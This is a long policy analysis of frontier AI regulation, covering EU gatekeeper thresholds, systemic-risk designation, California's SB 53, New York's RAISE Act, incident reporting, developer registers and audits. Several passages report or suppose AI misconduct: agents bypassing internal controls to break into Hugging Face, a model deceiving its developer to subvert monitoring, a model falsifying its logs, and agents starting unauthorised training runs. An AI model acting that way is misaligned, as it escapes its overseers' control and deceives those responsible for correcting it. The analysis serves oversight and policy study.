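- **Impact:** EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also provide the same service in at least three member states.
- **Gateway:** at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Entrenchment:** meeting both gateway figures in each of the last three financial years.

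A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months and can argue that its circumstances are exceptional. The Commission can also designate a company that misses some of them, after considering how easily its users can switch, its data advantages and its other businesses. The market-value condition applies to private companies because the Act accepts an "equivalent fair market value" where there is no share price. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 was roughly ten times the required amount.

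ChatGPT might eventually meet this test. The Act has no separate category for generative AI, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the search designation makes gatekeeper status less far-fetched. An assistant that books hotels or orders groceries might also fit the Act's definition of a virtual assistant, which covers software that responds to requests by giving access to other services. OpenAI's published user count first passed 45 million in 2025. If the Commission accepted that count for this purpose, the presumption of an entrenched position could not arise before 2028, although the Commission could act earlier on its own assessment.

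Gatekeeper status would be a poor guide to whether a hospital could operate without a model, because the test identifies companies that control access to customers and the resulting duties are meant to keep markets fair. A better test of operational dependence would assess what work would stop if the model became unavailable, how soon that would cause harm and how long a replacement would take. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors can similarly designate technology suppliers that banks and insurers could not easily replace. Röttger and colleagues leave dependence in critical services outside their study, so their user counts would not capture it.

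### Designation by judgment and the MetLife case

US financial law has a process for identifying companies whose failure would hurt many others. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability.

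Under guidance from 2012, the council first applied a numerical filter. It looked more closely at a company that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then mainly considered how large the losses from the company's failure might be (size), which other firms would bear them (interconnection) and whether competitors could take over the company's services (substitutability). The council also considered how much the company had borrowed, how quickly it might need cash and who already supervised it.

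In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, one of the largest American life insurers. MetLife sued, and a federal district judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation in March 2016. The council's guidance had committed it to considering how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it had assumed, without explaining the change, that MetLife was in distress and examined the consequences. It had also added up other firms' possible losses without properly allowing for collateral and similar protections, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. By that October, the council had released AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, the other three nonbank companies it had designated.

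The ruling did not forbid designation by judgment, and the council might have won if it had followed its own guidance and estimated the losses more carefully. But the case shows that a regulator may have to prove a lot about one company, and that the company can undo years of work by finding a weak step in the regulator's reasoning.

A numerical presumption shifts much of that burden to the company. ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, met the EU's numerical thresholds for gatekeepers and so had to produce evidence that TikTok was not an important gateway in Europe. It challenged its designation partly by arguing that most of its value came from China. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024 because ByteDance had not done enough to rebut the presumption.

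### Is a leading AI developer systemically important?

The Financial Stability Oversight Council could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic under its present power, which covers only companies that get at least 85% of their revenue or assets from financial activities. Congress would have to create a new one. The case for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Businesses and public services increasingly use models from a few developers for important work.
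2. If a developer stopped operating, or a serious flaw appeared in its model, its customers would all have trouble at once.
3. They could not all move to a competitor quickly, because competitors have limited spare computing power and may rent it from the same cloud companies.
4. The developer also owes large sums to suppliers, some of which have invested or borrowed in the expectation of being paid.
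5. Each company guards against its own losses and has little reason to pay for protecting everyone else.
6. The government should therefore identify developers whose failure would spread the most harm, and supervise them.

The financial part of this argument has the best evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the strain, because the payments fall due over many years and Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly. Amazon and Google are both suppliers and shareholders, so Anthropic's failure would cost them future sales and part of their investment. They could probably absorb the loss, but a smaller data-centre company that had borrowed heavily to serve one developer might not.

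There is much less evidence about customers. Revenue and user counts do not show whether a bank uses a model to draft emails or to approve payments, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether the bank has a replacement ready. A regulator trying to designate an AI developer would face the problem the council had with MetLife, with less data and no history of similar failures to study.

Treating a developer like a large financial firm also requires a justification. A bank can collapse within days if depositors withdraw their money while the bank's funds are tied up in long loans. An AI developer has no depositors. If it became insolvent, a court or a buyer could keep its models running while its owners lost their investment, much as an airline can keep flying during bankruptcy. Service would stop abruptly only if nobody paid for the computing power or if the model was unsafe to run.

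Competition also limits dependence, since many customers can send the same request to several developers' models. This works well for one customer during a short outage, but less well if millions switch at once or if the backup model runs in the same data centre as the one that failed. When the models share a data centre, the cloud company is the weak point, and designating one developer would not address that weakness.

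Investors might also take designation as a promise of rescue, and so lend to the developer at lower rates and watch its risks less closely. Congress could say that it would not save the developer, but investors would find that hard to believe about a company the government has just called too important to fail. Supervisors might reduce the danger by requiring tested plans for moving customers elsewhere and winding the company down.

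These objections are strongest against copying bank rules, which mostly require a firm to hold enough capital and cash. Extra cash might help a developer survive a bad year, but it would not stop a flaw in one model from affecting thousands of businesses. Regulators could deal with that problem more directly if they had the power to find out which critical services depend on the same model and to require backup plans for them. Their findings would also provide some of the evidence needed for a later decision to supervise the developer's finances.

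### A developer with no public release

Suppose a private company trains a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in most computer networks, but never offers it to anyone outside the company. Its 2,000 employees use the model to write software and train a successor, and investors cover the costs.

The company has no customers, so the Digital Services Act count and the gatekeeper figures are zero. Ball's count is also zero, unless employees count as users. Röttger and colleagues would include private interfaces for employees, but 2,000 users would be far below any plausible threshold. If the company failed, its investors might be hurt, but hardly anyone else would notice that the model was gone.

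A model kept internal can still be stolen, misused by staff or slip out of its developer's control. OpenAI's agents, for instance, were not serving customers when they broke into Hugging Face. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by outside users, but it also removes the outsiders who might notice that something has gone wrong.

In the EU, whether this company is covered depends on more than the compute threshold. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models that providers place on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Purely internal use can also fall outside the Act unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. California's law covers this company if it has trained a frontier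 model, even if it releases nothing. Ball's spending test would also cover it if it spent enough, and its safety plan would then have to address internal use.

A company can also affect millions of people without having any users in the legal sense. It might sell software that its private model wrote, or trade shares on the model's advice. People who run the software never send the model a request, so Röttger and colleagues would treat them as indirectly exposed and leave them out of the user count. Including them would make the count almost impossible to define, but a flaw in the software could still affect them all.

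### The harms that rise with reach

User numbers are a good guide to harms that build up gradually through ordinary use. A chatbot's slanted answers to a political question may have a tiny effect in one conversation, but across 185.6 million people they could influence public opinion. Röttger and colleagues give bias and misinformation as their main examples, and note that a model doesn't have to be especially capable to cause them. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

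More users mean more attempts at misuse. If one person in 10 million wanted to use a chatbot to plan a mass attack, a service with 100 million users would have about ten such people, and one with a million would probably have none. How much damage an attempt could do depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and a single determined user could do serious damage with a very capable model.

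The risk of disruption to hospitals, banks or power companies depends more on how much they rely on a developer's models than on how many users the developer has, since a few customers can matter more than millions of casual users. Financial losses depend on debts, contracts and shareholdings, which can be very large before a product is popular. None of these measures predicts theft of a model's weights or loss of control inside the developer. Those risks depend on what the model can do and how well the company guards it, and they can be greatest in the months before release, when the model has no outside users.

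## What developers above a threshold must publish, report and register

A developer that crosses a legal threshold must publish some documents on its website and send other reports to a government office that keeps them confidential. It registers by giving a regulator its name, owners and contact details, so that the regulator knows which companies it oversees.

These duties also take effect at different times. Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model in March, lets its staff use it until September and then releases it. Under California's SB 53, the developer doesn't have to publish anything about that model until September. In the meantime, state officials may receive a confidential summary of the risks of internal use, and the developer must report certain serious incidents to them within 15 days. But California has no register of developers, so if a little-known one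 sends nothing, officials may not know to ask.

### California's duties by tier

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the duties divide between the two tiers like this:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
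| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
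| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty in the Act | None for breaking the duties above | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report contains basic product information for customers, such as which languages the model handles and which uses the developer forbids, but it can leave out all tests for dangerous abilities. A large developer has to summarise those tests if it ran them to assess catastrophic risk. Either can put the information in a system card, the technical document that many developers publish with a new model.

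The transparency report is due when the developer deploys a model, and the Act defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly for testing doesn't count. A model used only by the company's own staff therefore needs no transparency report, and California relies on the framework and the confidential summaries to cover it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively internally and how it handles the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

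A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to send. It would probably be breaking its own framework, which must describe how it assesses that risk. But Gluck points out that neither California nor New York requires any specific test, so two developers could comply by summarising very different amounts of work.

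Developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

### Which incidents developers must report

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

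- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

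If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the first item would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt as a result. Many people would consider such a theft the obvious case to include.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, appears to qualify only under the fourth item, if at all, because nobody is known to have been injured and the damage does not seem to have come near $1 billion. According to CNA, OpenAI said the agents had bypassed internal controls and reached the open internet. This would count only if they had deceived OpenAI, rather than exploiting a technical weakness, and if their conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, not provoke deception. If the incident qualified,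 OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to California. The state keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

Anthropic's three break-ins look less likely to qualify, because nothing public suggests that its models deceived the company.

In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe this as a high bar, well above the one in earlier drafts of SB 53. They expect it to save developers work but warn that governments may learn too little to deal with later harms. Singer helped write the California report that shaped the law, so he is not a hostile critic. The lack of information seems a bigger problem after 2026, since the year's two best-known incidents may both have fallen below the bar. A lower bar would cover near misses, which are more common than disasters and could reveal a weakness before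 anyone was hurt. CNA describes a federal bill that would take this approach by requiring companies to report attempts to evade human oversight.

### Employees and penalties

A state office has few ways of discovering incidents that developers fail to report. SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The section does not list journalists as recipients. It also does not cover engineers whose jobs are unrelated to safety, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

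The rules on proof favour the employee. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, for instance, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also give anyone who uses its anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation. It must share the complaints with its directors every quarter, except any director accused in a complaint. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

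Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $3 billion to spend but no revenue must still report incidents within 15 days, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. Employees, by contrast, can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and ask the court to award their lawyers' fees.

The fines are also small compared with the income of the companies that could face them. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit, or from customers and investors who conclude that it misled them.

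### New York's 72 hours and the EU's rules

New York copied most of California's duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text on the New York State Senate's website requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The larger differences are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its register.

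The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The precise deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice to the authorities | None required | Large frontier developers register by 1 January 2027 | Within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 operations, or of the provider learning that it will |
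| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
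| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In New York, a developer facing a deadly emergency would have to make the 72-hour report as well as the 24-hour notice, according to the regulator's guidance as relayed by Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

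The event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's engineers find signs that a model has falsified its own logs to hide what it was doing. They confirm this on 11 March, and nobody is in immediate danger. If the first signs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's report is due on 4 March, a week before the engineers confirm it. California's SB 53 leaves open whether an incident is discovered at the first signs or at confirmation, so its report could be due on either 16 March or 26 March.

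New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by investigating slowly. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to keep checking whether the 72 hours have begun while they investigate. The developer still makes the first judgment about what it reasonably believes, and it can amend its report later. The SEC's four-day rule gives listed companies more control because the clock starts only when the company decides that an incident is material.

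Under the European code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to tell the Commission within five days even if nobody was hurt. California and New York might never require a report of the same theft.

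The maximum fines differ just as much. If OpenAI reaches its forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1.05 billion, or 350 times New York's largest fine for a repeat violation.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of the reports each year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Because so few developers are above the threshold, officials may have to keep these summaries vague to stop readers from guessing who was involved.

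Officials can pass the reports to other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states that have no reporting law. California and New York would also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule if one existed, although New York would still require a copy at the same time.

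### The argument for registering developers

All these duties depend on the authorities knowing which companies have them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments should establish this before deciding what else to regulate. She first proposed a national register of large AI models in July 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly.

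She starts from the premise that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see. American agencies already keep registers of pesticides, medical devices and the companies that make those devices. Researchers can also buy a car or a device and take it apart. They can't do that with a leading AI model, because it stays on the developer's computers and trade secret law protects the methods behind it. Most of what governments know about these models comes from what the companies have chosen to tell them.

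Under Hadfield's proposal, a developer that wants to deploy an advanced model in a country would tell the government how much compute and data went into it, how many parameters it has, where the data came from, what tests the developer ran and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. Hadfield and her colleagues suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it as the point where officials stop understanding the technology, and did not claim that danger begins there.

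Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new hire may legally work. A foreign developer that did not register would lose its business customers, so the government would not have to take action against it abroad. If officials suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model.

Registration alone is a small burden on a developer, but a government that can suspend it decides who may sell AI, which is close to licensing. The legislature would need to specify what justifies a suspension and how a developer can appeal. Checks by buyers also don't cover models that aren't sold, such as one that only the developer's own staff use.

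In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar reporting scheme. Companies would have reported quarterly if they were training models with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have reported too. The bureau could then have asked about cybersecurity, control of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked before the bureau had made the rule final.

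The EU has something closer to Hadfield's register. Providers send the Commission confidential notifications that include their compute estimates, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

### New York's register

New York registers companies rather than models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the developer's name and every name it trades under, its main address, its New York offices and three people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

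It also has to name owners. A privately held developer lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one lists only those who own at least 50%. The practical gap is smaller, because federal securities law already makes investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares identify themselves publicly. New York's rule requires roughly the same disclosure from private developers, plus their recent past owners.

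OpenAI is private, so it probably has to name Microsoft, which held a stake of about 27% after a restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic became a listed company nine days after New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. If it had filed in that window, before listing, it would also have had to name FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, which owned about 8% of it until 2024. As a listed company, it may have nobody to name. Its co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through their special share, but the law doesn't specify whether votes without a matching financial stake count as a 50% "interest".

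xAI is a harder case. It is a subsidiary, and its parent, SpaceX, is listed. The rule for private companies applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, while the rule for listed companies applies if the parent is publicly traded. Read literally, xAI could fall under both. The regulator can settle this in the filing instructions, and SpaceX would appear on the list either way.

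The register gives outsiders much less information than a set of accounts would. It omits revenue, development spending and training compute, so readers can't use it to check whether an unregistered company should be registered. It also omits small investors, including those who own their stakes through special purpose vehicles. The regulator can ask for more in the filing than the law lists, but the published part may remain short.

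The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services, runs the register. It is still small. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reported that the state had budgeted $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act and that DIGIT's first employee was Marc Gilman, formerly general counsel of the compliance software company Theta Lake. Large frontier developers will share the running costs. If six of them split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, though the law requires "pro rata" shares without specifying what they should be proportional to.

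A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus whatever it owes towards those costs. A full year's delay would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, about what Anthropic earns in three minutes. The ban on operating without a statement could be a much stronger threat, but the section doesn't specify how the state would enforce it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against companies that fail to register.

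As far as is known, no developer's filing was public by early December 2026. That proves little, since companies have until 1 January to file and the law sets no date for publishing the first list. New York has meanwhile prepared to enforce the Act. Its Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

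The federal FRONTIER Act would create a public registry as well. A national registry would cover developers with no connection to New York, which the RAISE Act does not. If Congress wanted outsiders to check who is covered, the registry would have to show more than names and addresses, such as each company's tier and the figures that put it there. Private developers would resist publishing their revenue and spending, but Congress could let them report ranges.

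### The first year's record

SB 53's clearest result so far is that publishing a framework is now mandatory. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the Act took effect. Other leading developers already had safety policies. The legislature acknowledged this in the Act's findings, but said not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough.

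The number of incidents developers reported in 2026 is not public, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that the definition of an incident excluded most of what did, or that developers failed to notice or report incidents.

The best-known accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. As far as is known, no lawsuit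 or penalty under SB 53 had become public by December.

No published study appears to have scored developers on their compliance with the Act. The nearest substitute is from SaferAI, a French non-profit that scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not their compliance with the law. For example, SaferAI looked for numerical limits on acceptable risk and seldom found them, but SB 53 does not require them.

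### Can developers set their own rules?

Low scores like these support the most common complaint about SB 53, that a developer writes the standard it has to meet. Singer and Phillips-Robins confirm that the Act doesn't prescribe particular standards or methods, but they reply that a company must follow its framework once it has published it. The Attorney General can now sue a developer that breaks its own safety policy, whereas before 2026 the developer mostly risked embarrassment.

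This is a real change, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Suppose one company commits to delaying a release if a model exceeds a stated score on a biological weapons test, while another promises "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models. A court could tell fairly easily whether the first company had kept its word. The second has promised so little that a breach would be hard to prove, although the first is probably the safer developer. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how this might work, since OpenAI's defence relied on a sentence it had written and considered ambiguous.

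A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so the public may learn of a lower standard only after the company has begun using it. California does not require anyone to approve the change or accept the explanation. But because frameworks are public, outsiders can compare the old text with the new.

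*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead proposes that the federal government set binding safety standards for each developer's framework, based on the industry's best practices and revised regularly. ARI argues that transparency means little if only the leading companies can judge whether the standards are keeping up with the technology. Federal standards would stop companies from using vague wording to avoid obligations, but the government would need people who understand the work well enough to write them, and a poor standard would bind every developer.

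In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Neither body can write a company's framework, but a developer that has to describe its methods "in detail" will find it harder to meet that requirement with a vague paragraph if someone qualified reads it.

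### Reporting how AI builds AI

Developers increasingly use their own models for the research that produces the next ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped improve the model's training and support the release of later versions. Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build something better still. If the cycle speeds up, a developer's models could become much more capable between its reports to the government.

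In October 2026, ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The proposal aims to give the US government a closer look at this use while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

Anyone writing such a rule would have to choose what to measure. The share of code that models write is easy to count but is a poor measure of who is in charge. At one company, models might write 90% of the code for experiments that people have designed. At another, they might write only 30% but also choose which experiments to run and which results to trust, so that company has handed over more control. A useful report would also have to cover who can stop the work and how much faster it goes than with people alone.

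The 2025 paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that appears or grows because of AI-accelerated research. Reports triggered by such risks would involve less paperwork than scheduled ones and would keep sensitive methods out of routine filings. But developers would have to recognise the risk first, and the paper's other recommendations suggest that this could be difficult. The paper also recommends that developers keep understanding how their systems are trained and tested as the process becomes automated, and that they detect AI agents that start training runs without permission.

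Regular reports would show officials the trend before anyone declared an emergency. In a June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure recursive self-improvement (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). In return, OpenAI asked for the main state laws to be written into federal law and for states to be barred from adding their own.

Existing law covers part of this. In California, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes using a model to design its successor. But it can leave out AI-driven research that it does not consider a catastrophic risk, even if that research has doubled in speed since the last summary. In New York, summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. DIGIT can also consider adding reporting requirements there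 if it decides that they would help safety and transparency, so it could try to require reports on AI-driven research by regulation, without waiting for Congress or a new state law.

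## Audits, government testing and orders to halt for the largest developers

Published frameworks and incident reports give the public the developer's own account. Some laws and bills add outside checks for the largest developers. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer kept its own promises. A continuing assessment also covers whether those promises are good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Government testing before release examines the model itself, and a power to halt lets an official stop the developer from using or selling it.

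Suppose a private developer's framework commits it to withholding any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and its new model scores 55%. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company ran the test properly and recorded the score correctly. An assessor could conclude that the 60% limit is too high, or that the test leaves out the hardest steps. A government tester with secret material might discover that the model can help with those steps. If the company still wanted to release the model, only an official with the power to order a halt could stop it.

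| Duty | Question it answers | What the outsider sees | What the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow its framework? | Internal records, systems and staff, about once a year | A summary and a redacted report |
| Continuing assessment | Are the safeguards good enough? | The same, all year round, including internal use of models | A summary and a redacted report |
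| Government testing | What can the model do? | The model before customers get it | Little, if the test is classified |
| Order to halt | Is a catastrophe close? | Whatever evidence the official needs to justify the order | Depends on how much of the order is secret |

### Annual compliance audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California and New York do not require audits, although an early version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030.

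The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. Under the U.S. House text, the first audit is due within a year of the Act becoming law or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have worked with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

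The auditor could read unredacted documents, inspect systems and question staff, which is more than a shareholder in a listed developer can do. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Although these restrictions help protect secrets, they make it harder for the auditor to support a finding that the developer disputes.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explains any important departures. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out. This assessment could be the most useful part of the audit, because a company can publish an excellent framework and then ignore the people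 in charge of it.

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks. A developer that promised "appropriate safeguards" could pass every year.

### The White House accord and the 31 December deadline

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and largely concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

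In early December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force task force, under Jay Clayton, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported the deadline on 4 December.

The accord has no threshold because it applies only to the companies that signed it, and their obligation is only moral. The deadline is for hiring an auditor, which a company can do well before the two agree on how much the auditor may see. A firm that reviews safety paperwork for a week and a firm that tests unreleased models for six months both count as external auditors.

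Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues that voluntary commitments won't last because a company that spends time on safety risks falling behind competitors that don't. The accord partly addresses this problem because six rivals made the same promise at once. But none of them can be sure that the others' audits are as thorough as its own, and companies outside the accord have made no such promise.

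### How deep an audit can go

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They differ in how long the auditor works, how much the auditor can see and how far the conclusions depend on trusting the company:

- At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company.
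- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, looks at the organisation as well as its systems and takes less on trust.
- At AAL-3, the auditor has deeper access and needs stronger independent evidence for the company's claims.
- At AAL-4, checking is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a general baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The two higher levels depend partly on technical methods that don't exist yet. For example, an auditor would need a way to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, or that the company has disclosed all its large training runs.

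These levels would make the 31 December deadline easier to judge, since a company could state which level its auditor was working to. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because the auditor gets broad access but visits once a year and often has to rely on records the developer created.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose founder Miles Brundage led the paper, wants audits for every frontier developer, however small. AVERI's director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they behave as they do. If she is right, an audit that merits an AAL-2 rating today may merit less confidence in two years, even if the auditor does the same work.

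### Licensed verifiers for very large developers

The July FRONTIER Act would also require a very large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

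That definition allows a lot of risk if the benefits are large. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. A model with half that chance of causing the same disaster but only $5 billion in benefits fails, because its expected loss is $10 billion. The benefits may also go mostly to the developer and its customers, while anyone could be a victim. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster with any precision, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

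The bill largely lets verifiers choose their own assessment methods. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and procedures it wants to use, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides whether every part is adequate. Verifiers could compete with different methods and improve them without waiting for Congress. A developer could also choose the verifier with the least demanding method, although the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for all assessments.

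A verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer cannot soften a draft before officials see it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that plan is enough. If the verifier later concludes that new information undermines a favourable report, it would have to send a correction within seven days.

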